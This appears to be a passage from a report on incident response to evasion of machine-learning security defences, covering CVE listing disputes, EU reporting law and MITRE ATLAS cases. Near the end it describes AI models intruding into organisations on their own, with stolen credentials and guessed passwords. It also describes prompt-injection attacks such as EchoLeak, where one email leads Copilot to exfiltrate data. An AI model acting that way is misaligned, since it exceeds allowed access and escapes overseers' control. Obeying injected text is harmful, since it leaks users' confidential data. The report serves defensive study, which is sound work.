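MITRE runs the public list of CVE identifiers, and much routine security work starts from it. Spring and colleagues explain that scanning tools compare the software on a company's machines with this list. When US civilian agencies are ordered to patch "known" vulnerabilities, they usually take that to mean those in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which requires a CVE identifier for every entry. If a bypass has no identifier, the people who install patches may never hear of it.

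CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and evasion arguably fits this definition. Anyone who buys a malware filter expects that attackers cannot get malware past it at will. Spring and colleagues suggest that an acceptable error rate could count as such a policy. If an attacker gets three out of four altered files past a filter, the error rate is clearly higher than any customer would accept.

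Disputes over whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can also be costly. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes a missing access check in Ray, a program for running AI workloads. Security scans left it out because people disagreed about whether it was a vulnerability or a feature. Attackers exploited it for seven months, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion in hijacked machines and computing time. This was an ordinary software flaw, but customers could miss an unlisted bypass in the same way.

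The main objection to giving each vulnerable model an identifier is that an attacker can fool any model with enough effort. According to CERT/CC's general note of March 2020, VU#425163, known attacks take from seconds to weeks on ordinary computers. If every model has the flaw, the result would be a long list of entries that nobody could close. Many organisations also require their staff to fix listed vulnerabilities promptly, which they cannot do when no fix exists.

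Spring and colleagues, some of whom wrote that note, tested this objection by asking what would happen if VU#425163 received a CVE identifier. Under the rules at the time, an issue had to be counted as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, and should be counted if it violated the product's security policy. Gradient descent, the training method in question, has no owner to make that judgement, but the second test arguably applied. The rules also called for one shared identifier when there was no secure way to use a method, so the entries would not have multiplied.

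The researchers concluded that the rules favoured assigning the problem an identifier. Several of them, and analysts at CERT/CC, still preferred to list it as a general type of weakness. They were concerned that the algorithm had no owner, that attackers can reach some models more easily than others, and that the only known remedy was defence in depth.

Rating the severity was just as awkward. The standard formula is based on a reasonable worst case, and since the same algorithm might be used to steer a car, the result was 10.0, the highest possible score. Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable. CERT/CC had left the note's severity fields blank.

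They then considered identifiers for individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular object detectors. Advice about a particular model can be more specific, such as to switch to infrared cameras. They expected at most several hundred such entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers issued in 2019. AI is used much more widely now, so the number would probably be higher, but still manageable if people listed only documented methods against named products.

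The objection to listing the general weakness is therefore much weaker when applied to a repeatable bypass of one product. Some vendors already list and repair such cases. Apple fixed CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, by improving the machine-learning models. The Cylance bypass also had a named product, a documented method and a patch, but it received only a CERT/CC note.

### The Proofpoint email filter

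The clearest precedent for giving an evasion an identifier involves Proofpoint's email filter. Pearce and Landers (2019) released the code behind their talk at DerbyCon, a security conference, in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*. They trained a copy of the model on the scores that the filter put in message headers, then studied the copy to learn what improved a message's score. According to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces the ATLAS record, they then got malicious emails past the live system.

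An outsider could obtain scores by emailing an address that did not exist. If the filter passed the email on, the company's mail server might return it to the sender with the scores still attached.

MITRE published CVE-2019-20634 on 30 March 2020, more than six months after the talk. Proofpoint accepted in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that all versions of its Email Protection product were affected, but disputed the impact. It said that the copied model detected only spam, not malware, and that the score was an intermediate value that did not directly determine what was blocked. Most customers also used a newer engine that adapted to each recipient, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes.

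These points reduce the danger but do not remove it. Customers without the newer engine had less protection, and frequent rule updates do not necessarily change what a model has learned. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses and, if they wished, to remove the scores from the headers. Both steps stop attackers from collecting more scores but do not change the model, so an attacker who had already built a copy could keep using it until Proofpoint changed the original.

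Proofpoint rated the problem 3.7 out of 10 (low), and MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* gives the same score. The calculation counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it covers the leaked scores but not any malicious email that gets through as a result. Counting a small loss of integrity as well would raise the score to 4.8 (medium). The entry treats the case largely as an information leak, which administrators could stop by changing a setting. That may be one reason the problem received an identifier and the Cylance bypass did not.

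### The archive that lost its identifier

The malformed archive of 2026 had the opposite outcome. Its header named the wrong compression method, so scanners that relied on the header read only meaningless data. Maruccia's *New "Zombie ZIP" attack can evade most antivirus scanners* reported a claim that about 98% of the engines tested on VirusTotal missed the archive. CERT/CC reserved CVE-2026-0866 for the problem in January and published its note on 9 March.

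Some malware analysts objected that ordinary archive programs could not open the file either, which made it much like a password-protected archive. CERT/CC had believed that the standard tools in Windows and Linux could open it, but further tests showed that they could not. CERT/CC rejected the identifier on 18 March, according to the CVE record reproduced by the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), and had retracted the note by 24 March. Cisco confirmed that its ClamAV scanner could not read such files but treated the report as a suggestion for making the product more robust.

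The archive fooled parsers, not trained models, but the reason for the rejection is relevant to evasion. An attacker would need a special program already running on the victim's machine to unpack the hidden content, and antivirus software could catch that program. Evasive malware doesn't need a separate program, because Windows runs it like any other software.

CVE-2019-19680 is a closer comparison. Malformed emails carried malicious attachments past Proofpoint's scanner to recipients who could open them, and Proofpoint (2020) called this a vulnerability. An evasion that gets working malware past a whole product has the same effect, even though no parser has failed.

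### How the catalogues record these cases

MITRE also keeps a list of general weakness types, called CWE. CWE-1039 fits evasion best, as it covers automated recognition systems that do not properly handle inputs altered to mislead them. The entries in GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism* show how loosely people apply it.

One entry, CVE-2025-26644, concerns Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system. Microsoft assigned the identifier itself, rated the flaw medium and released a patch in April 2025. Another concerns AiDex, a chatbot in which a malicious user could list other people's credentials by manipulating the prompt. A third describes a flaw in the part of Cisco's Snort engine that inspects file transfers, without mentioning a trained model. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files the Proofpoint case under "Incorrect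 Comparison", so a search for CWE-1039 would miss it.

Such labels make counting difficult. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) therefore used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 2,000 entries (1.57%) concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software that AI systems depend on. Only about 670 (0.52% of all entries) involved attacks on AI itself, though the number of such disclosures had grown since 2024.

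The 670 entries cover every kind of attack on AI, so evasions of security products must be fewer. The total also depends on what people chose to report and what the CVE programme accepted. The Cylance bypass is not among the entries, partly because of its date, but a similar case from 2024 would also be missing if it had received only a note.

### A separate process for model flaws

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a parallel system for problems that don't fit well in the CVE list. They define a flaw as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Vendors would publish that intent and scope in a model card, a standard description of a model. Automated checks would help reproduce reported flaws, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

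Their treatment of errors suits security filters well. A vendor learns little from one missed spam email, and may need only new training data to fix even thousands. A report is valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way round the filter. This is essentially the distinction between ordinary misses and evasion, and the panel could apply it more easily with a bypass rate measured on unrelated files.

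The independent panel matters because vendors can reject valid reports by citing statistics that outsiders cannot check and claiming that the model is performing as expected.

The weak point is that vendors write the model cards. In a June 2026 card, Proofpoint (2026) states that its detection systems are meant to detect and prevent threats including malware, phishing and spam. A repeatable way of getting phishing past them would plainly fall outside that intent. If a vendor promised only to "help identify" threats, it could argue that almost any failure fell within its stated intent. The panel would therefore need the power to judge a product by how customers reasonably use it.

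### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month.

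The manufacturer files each report once, on a shared platform. The report goes to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment, and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team then passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold. The team can delay this step on security grounds, which could matter if the bypass still works.

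Suppose an antivirus vendor learns that attackers have used a bypass on 22 customer machines. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe a vulnerability as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. The attacks on those machines meet the exploitation part of that definition, but Skylight's experiments would not have met it, because the researchers attacked their own machines.

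It is less clear whether a model's blind spot is a vulnerability. The Act defines the term broadly, as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and a repeatable bypass fits that definition. The CVE dispute does not settle the question, since a CVE identifier is optional on ENISA's reporting form.

The rule on severe incidents could also apply. One of its tests is whether an incident has led, or could lead, to malicious code running on a user's systems. Read literally, this might cover every piece of malware that a filter misses, so the company in the running example could have to file dozens of reports a day. Regulators are unlikely to want that. It would be sensible to require a report only when there is evidence that attackers have a method they can reuse, but vendors should not assume that regulators will adopt this limit.

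The start of the 14-day period for the final report is also uncertain. ENISA gives a patch as an example of a corrective measure, but its form has a field for the date when a "corrective or mitigating measure" became available. If a narrow cloud rule counts as such a measure, the 14 days could run out before the vendor has finished repairing the model. In that case, the vendor should describe the rule as temporary and say what work remains.

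The Act covers cloud processing that the manufacturer provides and the product needs in order to work (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024). This probably includes the cloud scoring behind an antivirus agent. A filter that a company buys purely as an online service is more likely to fall under the NIS2 Directive, described below.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in its guide *CRA reporting obligations* that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. The firm also suggests considering a voluntary report when the classification is uncertain. This is good advice for a bypass that attackers are using, because leaving national response teams uninformed is worse than spending some of the vendor's time on an unnecessary report.

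### Other reporting rules

Several other laws may require a report, mostly from the organisation that suffered the intrusion.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Main deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Organisations in important sectors, including many cloud providers | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
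| DORA (EU) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident involving their information technology | Four hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after noticing it, with later updates |
| AI Act, Article 73 (EU) | Mainly providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious harm to people, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days, less in the gravest cases |
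| Securities and Exchange Commission rule of 2023 (US) | Companies listed on US markets | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident and 24 hours for a payment, under a final rule that CISA has to issue |

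Under NIS2, DORA and the US rules, whether an incident must be reported depends on the harm it causes, regardless of how the attacker got in. If malware gets past a machine-learning defence and stops a hospital's computers, the hospital has to consider whether NIS2 requires a report, just as it would if the attacker had used a stolen password. A bank in the same position has to consider DORA. The bypass matters later, when the organisation reports the cause.

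The vendor's reporting duties are less clear. A blind spot in a product does not disrupt the vendor's own operations, so it may not count as an incident at the vendor under NIS2. It could count for a provider of hosted email filtering if the failure of its service causes considerable damage to customers. The US securities rule covers incidents on a company's own information systems, so it would not normally require the vendor to disclose a bypass on customers' machines.

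A bypass is unlikely to require a report under Article 73 of the AI Act at present, because most model-based defences fall outside the Act's high-risk category. Its list of high-risk uses excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity and systems that detect financial fraud. Under its introductory text, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. An amendment in 2026 also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

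### Sharing what happened

Legal reports go to authorities, which may not pass the technical details on to other defenders quickly. MITRE's ATLAS team launched a separate channel, AI Incident Sharing, in September 2024. Trusted contributors submit reports about real incidents, and MITRE distributes anonymised versions among them. Colter and colleagues based the reports on STIX, a standard format for exchanging threat information, so that security tools can process them.

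Sector bodies can reach organisations that would never join an AI project. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms exchange warnings, was one of the partners in the ATLAS work. Spring and colleagues cite medical devices as a precedent, where regulation and a similar body for the health sector helped manufacturers and security teams learn to handle vulnerabilities together.

After a bypass, a bank could share the search pattern, the number of harmless files it matched, the product version and the dates of the attack. Other members of its information-sharing group could then search their own records. The bank should remove customers' data and employees' names. It should also agree the timing with the vendor, because attackers will learn what to change if the pattern leaks from the group.

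## What the recorded cases show about model-based defences

MITRE ATLAS is an obvious source of evidence on how attackers bypass model-based defences in practice. Its July 2026 data file contains 68 case records, labelled as 18 incidents and 50 exercises. Only 12 concern an attack on a model-based defence, and only two of those describe a bypass that caused a known loss.

### Counting the cases

A record counts here only if a trained model helped decide whether to block malware, phishing or malicious traffic, or whether to accept someone's identity. Someone must also have tried to get an input past that model, or sold a tool for doing so.

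| Case and date in ATLAS | MITRE's label | How far the attack got |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform's face check, 2020 | Incident | Past the whole check |
| ID.me identity check, 2020 | Incident | Past the whole check |
| Phishing-page detector, 2022 | Incident | Past one component, but others flagged the pages |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Incident | On sale to criminals, with no named victim |
| Skynet, 2025 | Incident | Failed against the models that researchers tested |
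| Cylance, 2019 | Exercise | Past the product as the researchers had set it up |
| Proofpoint, 2019 | Exercise | Past the live email filter |
| Palo Alto Networks, malicious traffic, 2020 | Exercise | Past a model resembling the company's own |
| Palo Alto Networks, botnet web addresses, 2020 | Exercise | Past a publicly available model |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | Exercise | Past the model |
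| Kaspersky, 2021 | Exercise | Past the model with most altered files |
| Mobile face check, 2024 | Exercise | Past the face match and the tests for a live person |

A slightly different rule would change the total. The rule used here excludes the ransomware variants on VirusTotal, because MITRE classes that case as poisoning, and the Clearview AI leak, because nobody tried to fool the model. It also excludes two attacks on the safeguards of Microsoft's AI services; including them would raise the total to 14. The face identification service is the most doubtful inclusion, because MITRE does not say whether the service controlled access to anything.

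Eight of the first 18 records in the catalogue meet the conditions, but only four of the next 50 do. Most of the later records concern chatbots, AI agents and tampered models. That shift reflects what people study and submit, so it is not evidence that evasion of security products has become rarer.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

From 2018, fraudsters in Shanghai got past the face check on a government tax platform and issued fake invoices through the platform. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, they bought photographs and personal details on an online black market. They turned the photographs into videos of faces that blinked and nodded, then used a modified phone to send the platform those videos instead of the camera's feed.

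The South China Morning Post puts the value of the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. MITRE writes that the fraudsters collected $77 million, and Raff and colleagues repeat the figure. This is probably a misunderstanding, since someone who sells a fake invoice does not normally receive the amount printed on it. The published accounts include neither the fraudsters' earnings nor the tax the state lost.

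Yuan (2021), writing in a Shanghai newspaper, reported that investigators discovered the face-check bypass through a large invoice-fraud case. In Yuan's account, the people who made the videos helped the invoice fraudsters, and also helped others get past checks in apps for payments, security and government services. MITRE instead describes only two people, who carried out the whole scheme. If Yuan is right, the bypass was closer to a service for other criminals, and the tax platform was only one of its targets.

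Zhu reported in *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* that two people went to prison and paid fines of up to 70,000 yuan (about $10,800). None of these accounts mentions a change to the face check. Prosecutors advised the public to protect their photographs and identity numbers, but this does little to help people whose photographs are already being sold.

Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints or, better, registration in person followed by a cryptographic key. Registration in person would make this fraud much harder, but fingerprints might not, because an attacker who controls the phone may be able to replace the fingerprint reader's data just as these fraudsters replaced the camera's. Retraining the face model would also have left part of the problem, because the platform would still have needed a way to check that the video came from a real camera.

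### The ID.me unemployment fraud

The man who wore wigs to get past ID.me's checks claimed more than $7.5 million in unemployment benefits and caused losses of at least $3.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. He received the 6.75-year sentence in May 2023 for both this fraud and a separate one involving business loans.

The face-matching model may have worked correctly, because the selfie and the licence photograph did show the same man. The more serious error was accepting forged licences. Frank on Fraud, a blog about financial crime, describes one licence as an obvious fake because the address had no city.

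Comparing each selfie with those from other accounts would have been a better test, because the same face appeared under dozens of names. ID.me told CyberScoop that it had made such comparisons for about 20.9 million accounts by 25 January 2022, and that on average eight in every 10,000 attempts would have gone to review. It is unclear whether the comparisons helped to catch this man. Frank on Fraud reports that his claims also shared phone numbers and a mailing address.

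According to court papers cited in The Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022), the investigation began in December 2020, after ID.me linked one man to 78 claims. The state approved and paid about 68 of them. But Frank on Fraud dates some of his claims to January 2021 or later, so 78 was probably the total known when prosecutors charged him a year later. They eventually counted at least 180.

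If the investigation did begin in December 2020, the man went on filing claims for about a year after ID.me had noticed him. Investigators may have let him continue while they gathered evidence, or perhaps nobody blocked his new accounts. Either way, identifying him did not contain the fraud, so a team that recognises a repeated face, phone number or address should at least hold further payments linked to it.

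ID.me presented the case as a success because its investigation had found the man. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* (2022) quotes a Washington Post report that disputed this, because the criminal complaint showed that ID.me's systems had missed the bogus accounts. The company deserves credit for the investigation, but the check was meant to stop false claims before the state paid them.

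MITRE blames flaws in ID.me's process "at the time", which suggests that ID.me later fixed them, but none of these accounts describes a fix. In February 2022 ID.me began letting government agencies skip the selfie step. EPIC's *CBS* (2022), a privacy group's summary, links this change to a privacy backlash and does not mention the fraud.

### The ProKYC tool

ProKYC is a tool that criminals can buy to open accounts under false identities. Its name refers to "know your customer" checks, which banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use to verify new customers. The tool forges identity documents and creates deepfake selfie videos that match them.

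Security researchers at Cato Networks discovered that a bypass was on sale, and MITRE dates the case to October 2024. MITRE does not name any exchange that lost money or describe any repair, so the case is good evidence that someone was selling a bypass but weak evidence of how often it worked.

A separate exercise makes the seller's claims more plausible. Testers at iProov, a company that sells face checks, sent face-swapped images to a mobile identity service. They got past both the face match and the liveness tests, which are meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Like the Shanghai fraudsters, they replaced the camera's picture. MITRE dates the exercise to 2024, six years after the tax fraud began.

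### Whether real attackers use simple methods

The attackers in the five incidents used wigs, altered logos, manufactured videos and a written instruction to a language model, none of which required them to calculate how the model worked. By contrast, the researchers in at least four of the seven exercises trained a substitute model to study, and in two of those exercises they used an optimisation algorithm to find the best manipulation.

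Simple attacks can still take preparation. The Shanghai fraudsters needed stolen photographs, special phones and modified software, but all they needed to know about the face model was whether it accepted a video.

The exercises also suggest that attackers can often bypass these models without mathematics. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks tested a model that recognised web addresses generated by botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The model detected more than 70% of the addresses from each of 16 botnet families. After one small, uniform change to the addresses, it detected fewer than 25% from each family.

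The known cases fit the claim that attackers prefer simple methods, but they are biased towards it because simple methods are easier to recognise. An investigator can spot a wig in a photograph, whereas a calculated change to a file may look like an ordinary miss. Attackers' habits may also be changing. The criminals whose test laboratory Sophos found in 2026 used AI agents to do in days what had previously taken weeks.

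A responder should still test simple manipulations first. They take little time to try, and a defence that fails against them needs repair whether or not more sophisticated attackers exist.

### Whether allowances for false positives become weak points

The evidence for this claim is much weaker. Cylance is the only one of the 12 cases in which a known allowance for harmless software may have contributed to the bypass, and even there the researchers were guessing.

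The other records don't include the information needed to test the claim, such as a list of exceptions or the reason for a threshold. ID.me may have accepted poor licences to avoid turning away honest applicants, but the published accounts don't establish that.

The claim remains plausible because every exception gives an attacker something to imitate. That is a good reason to review exceptions after a bypass, but removing them all would bring back the false positives that led to them.

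### Whether secrecy protects the model

Researchers in the exercises learned a lot about unpublished models. The Cylance team read patents, watched public talks and switched on detailed logging in the product. Proofpoint's filter put its scores in message headers. Kaspersky's researchers learned what the cloud model examined by taking apart the software that measured files on users' machines.

Secrecy can still make an attack less reliable. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with incomplete knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge. But if attempts are independent, an attacker with a 33% success rate has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. Secrecy therefore works better when the vendor also limits the number of attempts.

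Keeping the model's details secret made little difference to the two frauds with known losses, because neither fraudster needed to understand the model. ID.me declined to tell CyberScoop how many attempts a user could make before a suspicious photograph went to a human reviewer. Withholding that number is reasonable, but the limit itself matters more, because a generous one helps even attackers who don't know it.

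### Whether other layers save the day

Other layers stopped the attack in only one of the five incidents, when further components flagged the phishing pages with altered logos. The Proofpoint case is disputed. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the researchers left other parts of the filter alone, but they cite only Proofpoint's own response as evidence that those parts offer protection.

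In Shanghai, the platform checked both whose face was in the video and whether the person seemed to be alive. Both checks depended on video from a phone that the attacker controlled, so they were not independent layers. ID.me had a similar problem when it compared a licence with a selfie, because the same man had supplied both.

His mailing address was harder to fake, since he had to collect the debit cards somewhere. The Sacramento Bee reports that at least 18 cards in nine names went to his apartment. A layer of defence is most useful when it uses information that the attacker did not supply or cannot easily change. It also has to act in time, and here the address helped investigators only after the state had sent the money.

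The catalogue may understate how often layered defences succeed, because staff have little reason to write a case study when a second layer blocks a file.

### How likely attacks are

Raff and colleagues argue that attacks on models are improbable in most businesses, and that most companies should not accept a less accurate model to guard against them. They support this with a calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model harder to fool. If every error costs the same, and every attack fools the ordinary model, the harder model is worthwhile only when

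z < A × p

For example, if the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the harder model must be at least 94.05% accurate. In the running example, where 100 of two million files a day are evasive, the harder model could make at most about 100 extra errors a day. Including the cost of training it would further weaken the case for it.

Errors rarely cost the same, however, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A blocked spreadsheet wastes a few minutes, while one malicious file can lead to ransomware across a company. If a missed attack costs k times as much as any other error, the same model gives

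z < kAp / (1 − p + kp)

With k = 100, the company in the running example could accept almost 10,000 extra errors a day. The answer depends heavily on k and p, and few organisations know either. Raff and colleagues recommend having experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. This puts a probable upper limit on p, but attacks as rare as those in the example would require a sample of about 60,000 files.

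Raff and colleagues' conclusion is reasonable for a company that uses a model to forecast sales, but less relevant to antivirus vendors and identity checks. They themselves single out governments, banks and commercially successful suppliers of models as organisations that should worry. They also consider evasion realistic even when the attacker knows little about the model.

The review of real cases is also limited because it excludes attacks that relied on human effort alone, which would rule out a man using a wig as a disguise. It also suggests that attacks requiring full knowledge of a model are rare in practice because they are difficult. That may be true, but such attacks would also seem rare if they succeeded without anyone noticing.

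### Whether researchers assume too much

Eykholt and colleagues make a different objection, that researchers give hypothetical attackers too much knowledge and ignore the system around the model. Their main example is a published attack on software that looks for hospital staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who is assumed to have full access to the detection model.

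Even the less demanding version of that attack requires the attacker to know 30% of a week's record requests, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of about 140. Someone who could obtain the rest, along with the model, would probably work in the hospital's IT department and could bypass the detector more directly.

In tests, two standard attack tools each fooled an unmonitored image model in all 100 trials. A detector that looked for similar queries cut the successes against a hardened version of the model to 7 and 13. Attackers succeeded more often when they mixed in harmless queries, and nearly always succeeded when they used enough of them to exceed the detector's memory.

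These results support monitoring queries on a vendor's own service, but not where attackers have their own copy of the product. The ID.me fraudster also did not need a separate testing phase, because each false claim tested the defence and could also lead to a payment.

Eykholt and colleagues are also right that published research focuses more on attacks than on defences. They counted 21 papers about evasion attacks and four about defences against them at two leading security conferences in 2023. A reader who judged the danger from those papers alone would probably overestimate it.

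### The bypasses that nobody records

The number of recorded cases depends on how many bypasses happen, how many someone notices, and how many of those anyone publishes:

recorded cases = bypasses × share noticed × share published

The ATLAS count cannot be used to estimate how common bypasses are, because nobody has reliable figures for the share of bypasses that defenders notice or the share of those that they publish. To use invented percentages, two recorded cases would imply about eight bypasses if defenders noticed half of them and published half of those, but about 400 if they noticed 10% and published 5% of those.

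Some bypasses are easier to notice because money changes hands. Both cases with known losses are frauds that used false identities and left a trail of invoices or payments. A malware bypass may leave no such trail, so the lack of a confirmed malware loss among the 12 cases is poor evidence that malware filters are safer than face checks.

Vendors also have reasons not to disclose a bypass, since disclosure can alert other attackers, worry customers and give competitors material to use against them. Withholding details can protect customers, at least until a repair is ready, but the commercial reasons for silence remain afterwards. ID.me referred its case to law enforcement, but much of the public detail comes from the prosecution. Researchers, by contrast, have an incentive to publicise bypasses, because a successful attack on a well-known product makes a better conference talk than a failed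 one.

The EU's new reporting duty could give authorities a fuller count of cases, provided vendors treat repeatable bypasses as vulnerabilities. The public would benefit only if the authorities released the totals. Until then, an organisation can learn more about its own risk by checking a random sample of what its defence allowed than from the number of cases in a catalogue.

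## Which lessons carry over to attacks on other AI systems

Most of the newer records in MITRE ATLAS concern chatbots and agents (language models that can use tools such as an email account or a code repository). Attackers misuse them in two main ways. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its provider has forbidden. In a prompt injection, the model reads hostile text written by someone else, and the user may be innocent.

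Many providers put a filter in front of a language model to catch attacks. The filter is often a trained classifier with a threshold, so getting a request past it is evasion in the same sense as getting malware past an antivirus model. Attacks on the language model itself are less similar, because it writes answers or takes actions instead of returning a score.

### The EchoLeak flaw

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw, now known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's messages and files, leak confidential data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the recipient did not have to click on anything. When the recipient later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the email's instructions and send data to the attacker's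 server.

The attack got past a classifier meant to recognise injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limiting which sites the application could contact. Only the classifier used a model. The other two were ordinary software controls with gaps that engineers could close, and blocking the route by which data left would have stopped the automatic theft even if the classifier still missed the email.

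Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. Each of those products combined access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A vendor can check for that combination without knowing how an attacker will word the next email.

### Noticing

Defenders of a chatbot need the same kinds of outside evidence as defenders of a malware filter. The provider of a hosted model has one advantage over an antivirus vendor, because every attempted attack passes through its servers and can leave a record there.

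However, the monitor has to check more than the input. A jailbreak succeeds only if the model gives a forbidden answer, so a person or a program has to read the answers. But an injection may succeed even when the visible answer looks harmless. Reddy and Gujral note that a victim of EchoLeak would have seen what looked like a broken link or image, and that the answer concealed the email's role.

When an AI agent runs on its provider's servers, the customer's own logs may contain no record of an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software could not have recorded the transfer, and only the provider could search for victims.

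Sometimes the attacked organisation notices before the AI's developer does. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion into its data processing systems. About a week later OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Later that month Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

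The models carried out these intrusions without an attacker's prompt, but responders still had to find out what an agent had already done, as they would after an attack. Anthropic could search the runs retrospectively only because it had kept records of them.

### Confirming

Investigators can also replay the input with and without the suspected manipulation when other AI systems are attacked, but they have to repeat each run, as they do with language-model scanners. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that they need the raw output from the incident, since a replay may never reproduce it.

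Investigating an agent also requires a fuller record than investigating a malware filter, because an agent's behaviour depends on the earlier conversation, the documents it retrieved, its stored memory and the responses of its tools. The Coalition's list of data to log includes retrieved documents and tool calls for this reason. Investigators should replay the incident on an isolated copy with simulated tools, because an agent that leaked a file during the incident may otherwise leak it again.

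Deciding what counts as a failure is harder for a chatbot than for a malware detector. Analysts can usually tell whether a file is malware by running it on an isolated machine. There is no equivalent test for a chatbot's answer, because harm depends on the provider's policy, the level of detail and who is asking. Two careful reviewers may disagree about whether an answer about medicines is ordinary information or dangerous help.

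Providers often use another language model as the judge, which introduces errors of its own. These matter most when successful attacks are rare:

measured rate = r × s + (1 − r) × e

Suppose 1% of attempts truly succeed, and the judge correctly flags 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The measured success rate is then about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the counted successes are the judge's mistakes. The team should write down its definition of harm before testing and have people check samples of both the answers the judge flagged and those it didn't.

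Prompt injection is often easier to label. If an agent sent a confidential file to a stranger, responders can confirm it from the tool's log without judging the tone of an answer.

### Containing

When malware gets past a filter, responders isolate the machine because the program may still be running. The equivalent for a compromised AI agent is to stop it and cut off its tools and credentials. Improving the filter cannot recall an email the agent has already sent or protect a password it has already exposed.

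The team should pause the agent, revoke its access tokens and end its open sessions. It then has to list what the agent did, using the logs of the email server, code repository and other tools instead of the agent's own account. The list should include anything the agent wrote, because hostile text saved in a document or in the agent's memory can restart the attack.

Revoking the agent's own credentials may not be enough to contain it, because it may have obtained others. OpenAI's model used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face. During a test in May 2026, Google's Gemini guessed a password in one intrusion and found credentials in a public repository in two others. Responders therefore have to ask which other accounts the agent could have reached, as they would with a human intruder.

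The Coalition for Secure AI recommends different containment steps for different system designs. The table adds to its recommendations by covering models that anyone can download and listing what remains to be done after each step.

| System | Early containment steps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without memory | Tighten input checks and content filters, and reduce the randomness of answers | Answers that users already have |
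| Chatbot with memory | Isolate the session and clear the memory | Hostile text that someone has copied elsewhere |
| Assistant that retrieves documents | Quarantine the source and check what the assistant retrieves | Other copies of the document, and data already sent out |
| Agent with tools | Disable the tools and tighten permissions | Completed actions and exposed credentials |
| Downloadable model | Warn users and stop offering the affected version | Every copy that people already have |

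Reducing randomness is the weakest of these measures. It makes the model give its most likely answer more consistently, so an attack that already works most of the time may then work every time. Clearing the memory is useful but destroys evidence, so the team should copy the memory first.

A provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and customers did not have to install anything. A bad fix would also reach everyone at once, so the case for a staged release is at least as strong as for antivirus updates.

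A developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) after releasing them. People with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or retrain it to remove its refusals. Antivirus customers also have copies of the detection model, but they usually accept updates because they want protection. Someone who is misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version. So for models with released weights, most of the work on misuse has to happen before release.

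### Taking attackers to court

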